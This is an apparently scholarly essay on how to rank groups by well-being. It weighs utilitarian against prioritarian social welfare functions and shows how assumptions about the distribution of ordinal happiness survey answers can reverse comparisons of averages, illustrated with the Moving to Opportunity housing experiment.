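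A remaining objection, from Sen and Weymark, is that the utilities come from comparing gambles, so they need not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, a certain well-being of 5 is better for someone than an even chance of 0 or 10, although the average well-being is the same. All four premises can still hold, but adding up utilities then means adding up square roots of well-being, which is what a prioritarian does. The theorem then implies that having two people at 5 is better than having one at 0 and another at 10.

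Deriving utilitarianism requires a fifth premise, Bernoulli's hypothesis, on which one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more well-being on average. This implies that risking all of one's well-being for an even chance of doubling it is just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first. They suggest that, since the other premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That is a fairly weak reason to accept the hypothesis. Their more useful conclusion is that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk, so anyone who accepts the first four premises and thinks people should be cautious with their own well-being ought to be a prioritarian.

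Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, calling the dispute with Sen "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves argues that before expected utility theory, nobody had fixed what it meant for one difference in well-being to be twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi could settle the meaning by using utilities, so, contrary to Sen's objection, there was no separate quantity that the utilities failed to measure.

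Even if Greaves is right, the defence gives little support to averaging survey answers. People don't choose a number from 0 to 10 by comparing gambles, so Harsanyi's argument doesn't imply that moving from 3 to 4 adds as much utility as moving from 7 to 8. A researcher would have to show that separately.

Harsanyi also argued that the right ranking is the one a rational person would choose with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. The result again depends on how that person should treat risk. Harsanyi used expected utility theory and arrived at a sum of well-being. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone who didn't know their place in society would focus on the worst position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Lara Buchak lets the chooser give extra weight to bad possibilities and arrives at a rank-weighted function.

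### The case for priority

Philosophers began to debate prioritarianism widely after a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit. Parfit used an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child will have a well-being of 20 and the sick child, who can get treatment there, will have 10. If they move to the suburbs, the numbers will be 25 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburbs, because total well-being is 34 there and 30 in the city. Many people feel that the smaller benefit to the sick child should matter more, and an Atkinson function ranks the city higher once α is above about 1.9.

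Parfit's explanation is that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are". This differs from valuing equality. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to the sick child matters more because of how badly off that child is, regardless of the healthy sibling's condition. Someone who values equality for its own sake must say that it would be better in one respect if the healthy child fell ill too, since that would reduce inequality. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and a prioritarian can avoid it.

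Valuing equality and giving priority to the worse off are different reasons for a ranking, and the ranking alone doesn't reveal which reason is behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that one can rewrite any prioritarian ranking as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. In the town example, which uses averages instead of totals, inequality takes 0.68 points off X's average and 0.20 off Y's at α = 3. Someone with either view could publish those numbers.

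In *Equality and Priority* (1997), Parfit warns that figures like those for Nagel's children "misleadingly suggest precision", and doubts that precise differences in well-being between people exist even in principle. If he is right, there is little point in arguing whether α should be 2.0 or 2.1, and close rankings like that of X and Y at α = 2 are best treated as ties.

Utilitarians can reply that intuitions about such examples are unreliable. Most real choices involve money, medicine or time, which usually do more for people who have little. Someone used to those choices may treat the increase from 20 to 25 as smaller than it is, even when told that the numbers already measure well-being.

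Other arguments for priority start from the separateness of persons, but separateness alone doesn't imply that the worse off should have priority. It makes sense for someone to put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, where one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. His objection is a reason to compare people's losses and gains one by one, but it does little to explain what makes one person's claim stronger than another's.

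Adler's approach fills that gap by giving each person a claim to whichever of two outcomes would leave them better off. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer from Iris to Juan, who is worse off, Iris has a claim against the transfer and Juan has a claim for it, with equal amounts at stake. If people's levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, Juan's must be the stronger, so the transfer is an improvement. A utilitarian will reject that condition and say that the strength of a claim depends only on how much the person stands to gain or lose. Adler's framework doesn't show that this is wrong, but it does explain why other people's levels of well-being shouldn't affect the strength of a claim. Juan's claim rests on his own situation, and it is hard to see why a stranger's well-being would weaken it.

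### Objections involving risk

Prioritarians have trouble with choices whose results are uncertain. In an example based on one of Adler's, a risky policy will leave either Lillian at 70 and Maya at 30 or the reverse, with equal probability. A safe policy gives both of them 48. Each woman's expected well-being under the risky policy is 50, so if expected well-being is the right guide to what is good for a person, that policy is better for both. But a prioritarian who adds the square roots of their well-being will rank 48 and 48 above 70 and 30, whichever woman gets the 70. Choosing the safe policy therefore goes against the expected interests of everyone affected, which violates Harsanyi's third premise.

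Prioritarians have responded in different ways. Ex post prioritarians apply g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes. They choose the safe policy and reject the premise. Ex ante prioritarians apply g to each person's expected well-being, so they choose the risky policy. They respect everyone's expected interests, but prefer a policy that is certain to produce an outcome they themselves consider worse.

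Adler finds that harder to accept. Whatever happens, one of the two women would have chosen the safe policy if she had known how things would turn out. Adler adds that the conflict arises for every function that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, not just prioritarian ones. He acknowledges that some will see this as a reason to give up the principle and be utilitarians.

Ex post prioritarianism looks less convincing when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. Suppose a policy will put a whole population at 8 or a whole population at 2, with equal probability, and the alternative is 4.6 for everybody. The square root function ranks the alternative higher, even though the gamble has an expected well-being of 5 for each person and can't create inequality. A compromise is to calculate the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and average those. This method favours the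 gamble here, by 5 to 4.6, and still favours the safe policy for Lillian and Maya. The drawback is that people whom a policy doesn't affect can change how it ranks, as Rick did.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, make a similar argument about single individuals. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose that someone will develop either a severe impairment, which would leave their well-being at 2, or a slight one, which would leave it at 7, with equal probability. They must choose a treatment before knowing which impairment they will have. One treatment would raise them from 2 to 4 if the impairment is severe, and the other from 7 to 9 if it is slight. Both give an expected well-being of 5.5, so the person has no reason to prefer either, and a stranger choosing for them seems to have none either. If instead two people each have one of these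 impairments and the stranger can help only one of them, it seems right to help the person at 2. Ex post prioritarians favour the treatment for severe impairment in both situations, and to the same degree. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the view fails to account for the moral difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between lives.

This objection uses the separateness of persons against the prioritarians who appeal to it. Porter (2012) replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to people's separateness, rather than a failure to notice it. Ex ante prioritarians can also accept the verdicts in both situations, because they apply g only after averaging over each person's possible futures. Prioritarians can also reject Bernoulli's hypothesis. If caution about one's own well-being is justified to the same degree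 that g favours the worse off, the patient should also prefer the treatment for severe impairment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ex post prioritarianism then satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle too.

These objections bear more on policy appraisal than on comparisons between existing groups, since nothing about X and Y is uncertain. But a similar issue arises when people's well-being varies over time. Prioritarians usually apply g to well-being over a whole lifetime, while surveys ask about life at present. If two people swap places each year, one at 4 and the other at 8, their lives are equally good, with an average of 6. A survey in any given year would still find one of them much worse off, and an Atkinson function with α = 1 would give an equivalent of 5.66. A researcher who applies such a function to one year's answers gives priority to people who are having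 a bad year, some of whom have had good lives.

### Averages as a utilitarian choice

A researcher can report a mean simply to describe a group, but ranking groups by their means is a utilitarian choice. Angner (2009), in *The Politics of Happiness*, makes this argument about the whole field. Supporters of happiness measures often present them as an alternative to economic measures such as GDP per capita, which critics fault for ignoring how income is distributed. Angner argues that the two kinds of measure rest on different accounts of what makes an individual well off, but on the same account of social welfare.

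In the economic approach, people are well off if their preferences are satisfied, and researchers use income or willingness to pay as a proxy. In the subjective well-being approach, well-being is a mental state such as happiness or satisfaction. Researchers using either approach then add up or average the individual figures. Replacing GDP per capita with average life satisfaction therefore changes what they measure, but they still ignore how it is distributed.

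Angner argues that comparing subgroups doesn't solve this problem. When researchers use happiness data to study gaps between men and women or between healthy and sick people, they compare averages, which hide inequality among the women or among the sick. Medians and the percentage who are "very happy" aren't utilitarian measures, but Angner finds them no better in this respect. The median for X is 6 and would still be 6 if the worst-off resident fell from 4 to 0.

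When the number of people changes, the average can also rise while the total falls. Angner mentions research finding that cancer patients were about as happy as people who had never had a cancer diagnosis. Such studies interview only the living, so they leave out patients who have died. If the resident of X with a well-being of 4 died, the town's average would rise from 6 to 7. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't solve this problem, because the equally distributed equivalent at α = 2 would also rise, from 5.54 to 6.86.

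## How the assumed distribution of well-being can reverse a ranking of averages

Even a utilitarian who cares only about average well-being often can't tell from survey answers which of two groups has the higher average. Two researchers with the same answers can disagree because they assign different numbers to the answer categories or make different assumptions about how well-being varies among people who give the same answer.

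Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, study the effect of renumbering the response categories, while Bond and Lang study differences in well-being among people who choose the same category. Both papers show that rankings can reverse even if everyone has the same reporting function.

### Renumbering the answer categories

Suppose that 100 people in each of two villages answer the GSS happiness question.

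| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 10 | 20 |
| Pretty happy | 70 | 45 |
| Very happy | 20 | 35 |
| Average with scores of 1, 2 and 3 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Average with scores of 1, 3 and 4 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

Barton has the higher average if the three answers are equally far apart. Ashby has the higher average if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 1.5 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", because fewer people in Ashby answered "not too happy".

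To see when this can happen, let s(k) be the score for answer k, and let F(k) be the share of a group giving answer k or a lower one. The difference between the averages of groups A and B is

Σ [s(k+1) − s(k)] × [F_B(k) − F_A(k)],

with one term for every category except the highest. Scores have to rise from each category to the next, but a researcher can make any gap as wide as they like. If A has a smaller share than B at or below every cut in the scale, all the terms are positive and A leads under every numbering. If A has a smaller share at one cut and a larger share at another, some numberings put A first and others put B first. Ashby has 10% against Barton's 20% at the lower cut, but 80% against 65% at the upper one.

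One distribution first-order dominates another if, at every level, its share of people below that level is no larger. To rule out a reversal by renumbering the answer categories, Schröder and Yitzhaki require this of the distributions of latent well-being. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that this is stricter than necessary. A person's score changes only when they move from one category to another, so dominance in the distributions of answers is enough.

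Kaiser and Vendrik trace these reversals to changes that affect people differently across the distribution. If a policy moves some people up from "not too happy" and others down from "very happy", its effect on the average depends on how far apart the answers are.

The same reasoning applies to regressions. To check whether renumbering could change the sign of an estimated effect of income, for example, Kaiser and Vendrik run a separate regression for each cut in the scale, where the outcome is whether a person answered at or below that cut. If income has the same sign in every regression, no renumbering can reverse its effect. Schröder and Yitzhaki's working paper, *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables* (2015), offers a graphical test based on whether a curve relating the two variables crosses the horizontal axis.

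Even when renumbering can't change the sign of an effect, it can change the relative size of two effects. Suppose that losing a job raises the share of people who are "not too happy" by 4 percentage points and the share who are "pretty happy" or worse by 1 point, while noisy housing raises both shares by 2 points. With equal gaps between the scores, losing a job is 1.25 times as bad as the noise. As the lower gap grows relative to the upper one, the ratio approaches 2, and as the upper gap grows, it approaches 0.5. Kaiser and Vendrik show that the ratios at the individual cuts always set such limits when the signs agree. This matters for researchers who use ratios between effects to estimate, from happiness data, how much compensation people would need for noise or pollution.

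### Differences inside the categories

Renumbering gives everyone in a category the same score, so it leaves out any differences between people who give the same answer.

Grouping incomes into a few categories can reverse the ranking of two groups' averages. Suppose that a survey records only whether people earn less than $30,000, between $30,000 and $60,000, or more than $60,000. Of ten clerks, six earn $25,000, two earn $40,000 and two earn $70,000. Of ten actors, eight earn $20,000, one earns $40,000 and one earns $2 million. The clerks have a higher average score however the three bands are numbered, as long as higher bands get higher numbers, but their average income is $37,000 and the actors' is $220,000. Bond and Lang mention acting as an occupation with this kind of distribution.

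With incomes, a researcher could ask for exact amounts. With happiness, nobody has a finer measure to check.

### Ranking groups without assuming a distribution

Bond and Lang give the condition for ranking group A above group B on a three-category scale without any assumption about the distribution. Write r₀, r₁ and r₂ for the shares of a group in the lowest, middle and highest categories, and put the two cut-offs between categories at 0 and 1. Fixing the cut-offs loses nothing, because a researcher can shift and rescale any cardinalization to fit them without changing which average is higher. A is certain to have at least as high an average as B only if three things are true:

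1. **Nobody in A is in the lowest category.** That category has no floor, so even one person there could be miserable enough to bring A's average below B's.
2. **Nobody in B is in the highest category.** That category has no ceiling, so one person there could be happy enough to lift B's average above A's.
3. **A's share in the highest category is at least as large as B's share in the middle one.** In the worst case for A, its members in the middle category are at 0 and those in the highest are at 1, which makes its average equal to its top share. In the best case for B, its members in the lowest category are practically at 0 and those in the middle are practically at 1, which makes its average equal to its middle share.

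This is a very demanding test. Suppose that 60% of A are "pretty happy" and 40% "very happy", while half of B are "not too happy" and half "pretty happy". A looks much happier, but it fails the third requirement. Its average could be as low as 0.4, while B's could be almost 0.5.

Real surveys rarely meet the first two requirements, because almost any large sample includes people at both ends of the scale. In the World Values Survey of 2010–2014, which offered four answers, none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents said they were "not at all happy". Bond and Lang still couldn't rank Malaysia above any other country, because every other country had some people in the highest category. They call the condition "unlikely to be ever satisfied", and none of their nine cases met it.

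Kaiser and Vendrik suggest that biology probably sets some limits on human happiness, but assuming limits doesn't help much in ranking averages unless they are very tight. Suppose that everyone's well-being lies between −1 and 2, so that the three categories are equally wide. A group's average could then be anywhere from r₂ − r₀ to r₁ + 2r₂, a range one unit wide. We could be certain that A has the higher average only if its share of "very happy" people minus its share of "not too happy" people exceeded the same figure for B by 100 percentage points, which is true of few real groups.

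### The ordered probit model

Most researchers therefore use the bell-curve model, known as ordered probit, and assume that everyone has the same cut-offs. A bell curve, or normal distribution, has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. With cut-offs at 0 and 1, the shares in the categories give two equations:

Φ(−μ/σ) = r₀ and Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = r₀ + r₁.

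Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. If Φ(z₀) = r₀ and Φ(z₁) = r₀ + r₁, then σ = 1/(z₁ − z₀) and μ = −z₀σ. The two unknowns, μ and σ, fit the two shares exactly, so three-category answers can't be used to test whether the distribution is normal.

In the textbook version of ordered probit, researchers also assume that all groups have the same spread and differ only in their means. The bell curve for the group with the higher mean is then the other group's curve moved to the right, so the person at any percentile of the first group is happier than the person at the same percentile of the second. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change this, so the happier group keeps the higher average under every cardinalization.

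If the spreads differ, the group with the wider curve has both more extremely happy people and more extremely unhappy people. The person at the 99.9th percentile may be happier in that group even if the typical person is less happy. For groups 1 and 2, the two cumulative distributions cross at

u* = (μ₂σ₁ − μ₁σ₂)/(σ₁ − σ₂),

where each group has the same share of people below u*. On one side of this point group 1 does better at every percentile, and on the other side group 2 does. A researcher who stretches the scale enough on the side where the group with the lower average does better can therefore reverse the averages.

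Bond and Lang prove that a ranking can be reversed this way whenever the groups' distributions are unbounded and differ only in location and spread. This includes the logistic distribution assumed in ordered logit. They add that in large samples, estimates of two groups' spreads will almost never be exactly equal. Failing to find a difference in a statistical test doesn't show that the spreads are equal. But the result doesn't extend to all distributions, because those with three parameters or with upper and lower limits can differ without crossing, as Bond and Lang note in the first version of their paper.

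Allowing unequal spreads can also produce odd results before anyone stretches the scale. Bond and Lang give this example:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Mean of the normal distribution | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 1.40 | 1.10 |

Group 1 has the better answers and leads under every renumbering, but its estimated mean is lower. More than half of each group is below the lower cut-off at 0, so both bell curves are centred below 0. Group 1's extra "very happy" people imply a wider curve, and the wider a curve with 55% of its area below 0, the lower its centre. Bond and Lang say that such results arise when the median answer is at one end of the scale. In American data, the median answer is usually in the middle.

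If a researcher assumed equal spreads instead, ordered probit would put group 1 ahead by 0.07 standard deviations. But with about 400 people in each group, a test would reject that assumption.

According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters showed in 2004 that ordered probit and ordered logit give very similar results to linear regression on the numbered answers. Many researchers have found this reassuring. Schröder and Yitzhaki reply that agreement between these methods can make a result seem more robust than it is, because another scale could still reverse it. Bond and Lang's example supports this reply, since standard ordered probit and linear regression both rank group 1 as happier, but their agreement depends on assuming that the groups have the same spread.

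### How a log-normal scale reverses the averages

Bond and Lang use one simple family of stretches to reverse results. To stretch the top of the scale, they replace each person's latent well-being h with exp(ch), where c is a positive number. This turns a normal distribution into a right-skewed log-normal one, which has a long upper tail, as incomes do. The group's average becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

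To stretch the bottom, they use −exp(−ch). This produces a left-skewed distribution with a long lower tail, and an average of

−exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

Both transformations keep everyone in the same order and the same answer category, so they fit the survey answers as well as the original bell curve does. But after either transformation, a wider spread raises the average when the upper tail is long and lowers it when the lower tail is long. The spread matters more as c rises, because c multiplies the mean while c² multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

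The two averages on the right-skewed scale are equal when cμ₁ + c²σ₁²/2 = cμ₂ + c²σ₂²/2. Dividing by c and rearranging gives the reversal point:

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

The sign of c shows which end to stretch. If the group with the lower mean has the wider spread, c is positive, and stretching the top helps that group. If the group with the higher mean has the wider spread, c is negative, and the researcher has to stretch the bottom, using the absolute value of c.

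In another of Bond and Lang's examples, reversing the ranking requires a scale that stretches differences at the bottom. In the first group, 20% are "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In the second, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. The second group has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.50, but also the larger standard deviation, 0.68 against 0.59. The distributions cross at the 13th percentile, and the first group is better off below that point. The reversal point is about −1.75, so a left-skewed scale with c above 1.75 ranks the first group higher, even though more of its members are "not too happy" and fewer are "very happy".

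This family contains only a small part of the possible transformations. A ranking that reverses only at an extreme value of c might also reverse under a milder transformation of another kind, so c is at best a rough guide to how robust a result is.

### The Moving to Opportunity experiment

Moving to Opportunity was an American housing experiment for families in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods. It randomly assigned the families who applied to one of three groups. One group was offered a rent voucher usable only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%, another was offered an ordinary voucher, and the control group was offered none. In a long-term follow-up, Jens Ludwig and colleagues asked participants the GSS happiness question and reported that the group offered the low-poverty voucher was happier than the control group.

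The table compares people who used the low-poverty voucher to move with people in the control group who would have moved if they had received one. The means and standard deviations come from fitting a separate bell curve to each group, with cut-offs at 0 and 1.

| | Controls | Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| "Pretty happy" or worse | 75.8% | 73.8% |
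| Mean (μ) | 0.444 | 0.596 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.794 | 0.635 |

A smaller share of movers than controls gave the lowest answer (17.4% against 28.8%), and a smaller share gave one of the lowest two (73.8% against 75.8%). The movers therefore have the higher average under every renumbering that keeps the answers in order. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.09 for the movers and 1.95 for the controls. These comparisons don't account for sampling error. Ludwig and colleagues estimated the effect of the voucher offer on average happiness with equally spaced scores, ordered probit and ordered logit, and each estimate fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

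The movers also have the higher mean under the bell curve, but the controls have the wider spread. For the controls, z₀ is −0.559 and z₁ is 0.700, so σ = 1/1.259 = 0.794 and μ = 0.559 × 0.794 = 0.444. For the movers, z₀ is −0.938 and z₁ is 0.637, so σ = 0.635 and μ = 0.596. Bond and Lang round the spreads to 0.79 and 0.63 and call them variances, but the calculation shows they are standard deviations. If they were variances, the reversal point would be about 1.9 instead of the 1.33 that Bond and Lang report.

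The two distributions cross at

u* = (0.596 × 0.794 − 0.444 × 0.635)/(0.794 − 0.635) = 1.20.

About 83% of each group is below this level. (Two bell curves with different spreads have cumulative distributions that cross only once, although Bond and Lang mention another crossing in the extreme left tail.) In the fitted curves, the movers are happier at every percentile below the 83rd and the controls are happier at every percentile above it. Since "very happy" starts at 1, the crossing is inside the top category, where the answers don't distinguish one person from another.

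With unrounded figures, the reversal point is

c = 2 × 0.1515/(0.6308 − 0.4028) = 1.33.

It is positive because the controls have the lower mean and the wider spread, so the researcher has to stretch the top of the scale. The table shows the resulting averages, which are comparable only within a row because each row uses a different scale.

| Scale | Controls | Movers | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
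| Normal | 0.44 | 0.60 | Movers |
| Right-skewed, c = 1 | 2.14 | 2.22 | Movers |
| Right-skewed, c = 1.33 | 3.15 | 3.15 | Equal |
| Right-skewed, c = 1.5 | 3.96 | 3.84 | Controls |
| Left-skewed, c = 1 | −0.88 | −0.67 | Movers |

At c = 1.33, each further unit of the original scale is 3.8 times as large as the one before. Going from 0 to 1, the whole width of the "pretty happy" category, adds 2.8 units of well-being, while going from 1 to 2, within the "very happy" category, adds 10.5. The resulting distributions are still less skewed than American incomes. Bond and Lang also suggest leaving the scale unchanged up to 1.20 and raising only the values above it. This works in principle, but differences above 1.20 would have to grow more than elevenfold for the controls' average to catch up.

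Bond and Lang offer a plausible explanation for the reversal. Moving may have made most people happier, while a small group who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods couldn't replace the social life they left behind. No amount of stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the ranking within this family, because the movers have both a higher mean and a narrower spread. In their 2014 paper, Bond and Lang call the idea that unhappiness varies much more than happiness the "Tolstoy assumption", and say that if it holds, the move very likely did raise average happiness.

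### How much the hidden differences matter

Kaiser and Vendrik accept that such reversals are nearly always possible with ordered probit, but call them "highly speculative" when renumbering can't reverse the result. A bell curve has no upper or lower limit, so if the spreads differ, there is always some level beyond which the group with the lower average does better. That level is often far out in a tail, where the survey provides no evidence that this group actually does better.

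Moving to Opportunity is a less extreme case, since about a sixth of each group is above the crossing point, but the evidence for the crossing is still weak. The controls' wider spread comes mainly from the bottom of the scale, where many more controls than movers are "not too happy". Slightly fewer controls than movers are in the top category. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, fitting one to the controls means that their extra unhappy people lengthen the upper tail as well as the lower one. Someone who doubts that happiness is distributed symmetrically has little reason to believe in that upper tail.

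With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the controls' average would equal the movers' if controls who answered "very happy" were on average 0.55 points happier than movers who gave the same answer. That is more than half the distance between "pretty happy" and "very happy". The fitted bell curves imply a much smaller difference, less than a tenth of the width of the middle category. Only the additional stretch at the top makes this difference large enough to reverse the ranking.

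But researchers who rely on renumbering alone also assume that "very happy" controls and "very happy" movers are equally happy on average, and nothing in the answers supports this either. A policy that moves people between categories may well also change how happy people are within them. For Moving to Opportunity, it seems sensible to conclude that the answers favour the movers but don't prove that their average well-being was higher.

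Bond and Lang concede that the more answer categories a scale has, the less plausible it is that differences within them would overturn a ranking. Dominance in the answers is therefore much better evidence on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one with three categories, although the top and bottom answers remain open-ended.

Researchers can also use other outcomes. If policy depends on whether someone has a condition such as severe depression, researchers can compare how many people have it without estimating an average. Bond and Lang regard the evidence that Moving to Opportunity reduced symptoms of depression as strong, and as better evidence of a psychological benefit than the answers about happiness.

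## When changing the well-being scale and changing the social welfare function are the same calculation

When Bond and Lang stretch the bottom of the happiness scale and recalculate the average, they do the same arithmetic as a prioritarian who accepts the original scale and gives extra weight to people near the bottom. Any such stretch therefore corresponds to an amount of inequality aversion.

### The identity

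Let uᵢ be the number that some scale assigns to person i, let g be an increasing and strictly concave function, and rank populations of equal size by

W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ).

If u measures well-being, W is a prioritarian function. On a new scale, u* = g(u), W is the sum u₁* + … + uₙ*, so if u* measures well-being, W is utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an argument that prioritarianism is only a kind of utilitarianism.

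When a researcher converts survey answers, r, into well-being with a function f and then applies g, the ranking of populations depends only on the combined function g(f(r)). A second researcher who starts from a different f can choose a g that gives the same combined function, and the two researchers will then rank every pair of populations the same way. We therefore can't work out f and g separately from rankings of populations, however many rankings we collect.

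Changing the well-being scale is equivalent to changing the social welfare function only when the social welfare function adds up a function of each person's well-being. No change of scale can turn the utilitarian function into leximin, or into a rank-weighted function, in which the well-being of people unaffected by a choice can change which option ranks higher.

### The exchange rate between average and spread

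Bond and Lang's formula for stretching the bottom of the scale, which turns latent well-being h into −exp(−kh), is also the Kolm–Pollak function with inequality aversion k. (Bond and Lang report stretches of the bottom as negative values of their parameter c, so k = −c.)

To find the equally distributed equivalent, e, for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, set −exp(−ke) equal to the average on the stretched scale:

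−exp(−ke) = −exp(−kμ + k²σ²/2).

Removing the minus signs, taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

e = μ − kσ²/2.

A group's score is its average well-being minus k/2 times its variance. Two groups tie when μ₁ − μ₂ = (k/2)(σ₁² − σ₂²), and solving this for k gives Bond and Lang's reversal point with the sign changed.

The table shows the equivalents for Bond and Lang's example in which stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking. The standard deviations in that example are 0.59 and 0.68.

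| k | Mean 0.50, narrower spread | Mean 0.60, wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The "pretty happy" category runs from 0 to 1 on this scale, so with k = 1.75, a small step at the bottom of the category counts e^1.75, or about 5.8, times as much as a step of the same nominal size at the top. This can be a claim about measurement, that the bottom step is 5.8 times as large, or an ethical claim, that the two steps are equally large but the gain at the bottom matters 5.8 times as much.

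One can read the penalty as a measure of inequality, as with any prioritarian ranking. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome argues that the badness of inequality can't be a side effect for prioritarians, because it follows mathematically from their formula.

Bond and Lang judge how extreme a stretch of the scale is by comparing the resulting distribution with those of income and wealth. In the United States, average income is at the 74th percentile and average wealth is at the 80th. If happiness were as skewed as income, but to the left, its average would be at the 26th percentile. For a prioritarian, the value of k that produces this skew implies that a society is only as well off as if everybody had the well-being of the person at the 26th percentile. The comparison with income may help someone decide whether a scale is believable, but it has no bearing on how much priority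 the worse off should get.

The formula is exact only for bell curves, but it is often close for other distributions when k is small. For towns X (4, 6, 8) and Y (5, 5, 7), it gives a reversal at k = 0.375, and the exact value is about 0.38.

There is no similar formula for the Atkinson family, because a bell curve always extends below zero and Atkinson functions can't handle negative well-being. Moving the zero doesn't solve this, because an option that nobody would want can then change the choice between two others, as *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) shows with an example. Two people are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 unit or raise one of them by 3. With zero set at their present level, the sum of square roots is higher if we help both (2 versus 1.73). Now suppose we could also make both of them 100 units worse off. If zero moves down to that level, the original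 options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the sum is higher if we help only one person (20.15 versus 20.10).

### Stretching the top

Bond and Lang's transformation exp(ch), which stretches the top of the scale, corresponds to a negative k. The equivalent becomes μ + cσ²/2, so for a given mean, more spread raises it instead of lowering it.

At c = 1.33, the reversal point for Moving to Opportunity, two people with well-being of 0 and 1 have exp(ch) values of 1 and 3.78, which add up to 4.78. If the happier person gives half a unit of well-being to the other, both are at 0.5 and the sum falls to 3.89. The transfer counts as a loss, which violates the Pigou–Dalton principle.

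Few would defend this as an ethical view, because it would mean caring more about happier people. But it is at least coherent as a view about measurement, since each step up the scale might represent a larger gain in happiness than the one before.

Stretching the lower end of the well-being scale can't reverse the Moving to Opportunity ranking, so if we accept the fitted bell curves as measures of well-being, giving priority to the worse off can't put the control group first. Within this family of social welfare functions, people can disagree about the ranking only if they disagree about how to measure well-being.

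### Whether the difference matters

Bond and Lang have little reason to separate the two interpretations, since either is enough to show that a ranking needs a further assumption.

Kaiser and Vendrik distinguish changing the well-being scale from changing the social welfare function. They define true happiness as a feeling whose intensity only the respondent can observe. If the gaps in intensity between adjacent points are wider at the bottom of the scale, changes there affect the average more. They say this should be "distinguished sharply" from the extra moral weight that a follower of Rawls would give to unhappy people. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, likewise separates the question of whether two people have gained the same amount of happiness from the question of whether their gains have the same value.

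A utilitarian and a prioritarian who do the same calculation still seem to hold different views, as long as feelings have intensities that we can compare in size. Suppose new evidence showed that all the steps on a happiness scale were equal. A utilitarian who had been using a concave function to correct the scale would drop the function, while a prioritarian would keep it to give more weight to the worse off. They would then disagree about cases on which they used to agree, even though neither had changed their moral view.

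But the argument is weaker if well-being is not a feeling. Plant notes that one could consistently treat well-being as a ranking of preferences, without magnitudes, and still accept that happiness reports are cardinal. Kaiser and Vendrik's distinction would then apply to happiness but wouldn't settle what a unit of well-being is.

### What fixes the well-being scale

Broome suggests that calling one quantity of well-being greater than another plausibly means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other to reach an overall judgement. On this account, a gain to a badly off person that outweighs a gain to someone better off is the larger gain. A prioritarian who wants to say that it is smaller but matters more would need another way to measure it. In the abstract of *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) raises a doubt about whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

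In *Lessons from economics*, Broome doesn't rule out prioritarianism, and he considers Harsanyi's theorem by far the strongest argument for it, because it implies that overall value is a sum with one term per person. But he thinks prioritarians then have to explain what quantities of well-being are without referring to how much those quantities contribute to overall value.

Greaves (*Antiprioritarianism*, 2015) calls this the "content problem" and distinguishes two responses to it. "Primitivist" prioritarians treat amounts of well-being as a basic notion that needs no definition. "Technical" prioritarians use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the numbers that represent a person's ranking of gambles in expected utility theory. Greaves argues that these are entirely separate theories, and that the intuition behind priority does not support the Technical one. In an abstract for the *Stockholm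 Philosophy Colloquium*, she calls the turn to this kind of utility "a retrograde step".

Many people feel that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. This intuition might not carry over to utility defined by choices among gambles, because far fewer people have any feeling about whether a unit of it should count for more at low levels than at high ones.

Adler replies, in an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, that u and g(u) are different measures because gains that are equal on one can be unequal on the other. The choice between them should be based on a theory of well-being, not "rigged" to produce a particular moral ranking. Once someone has chosen u independently, adding up u and adding up g(u) are different views.

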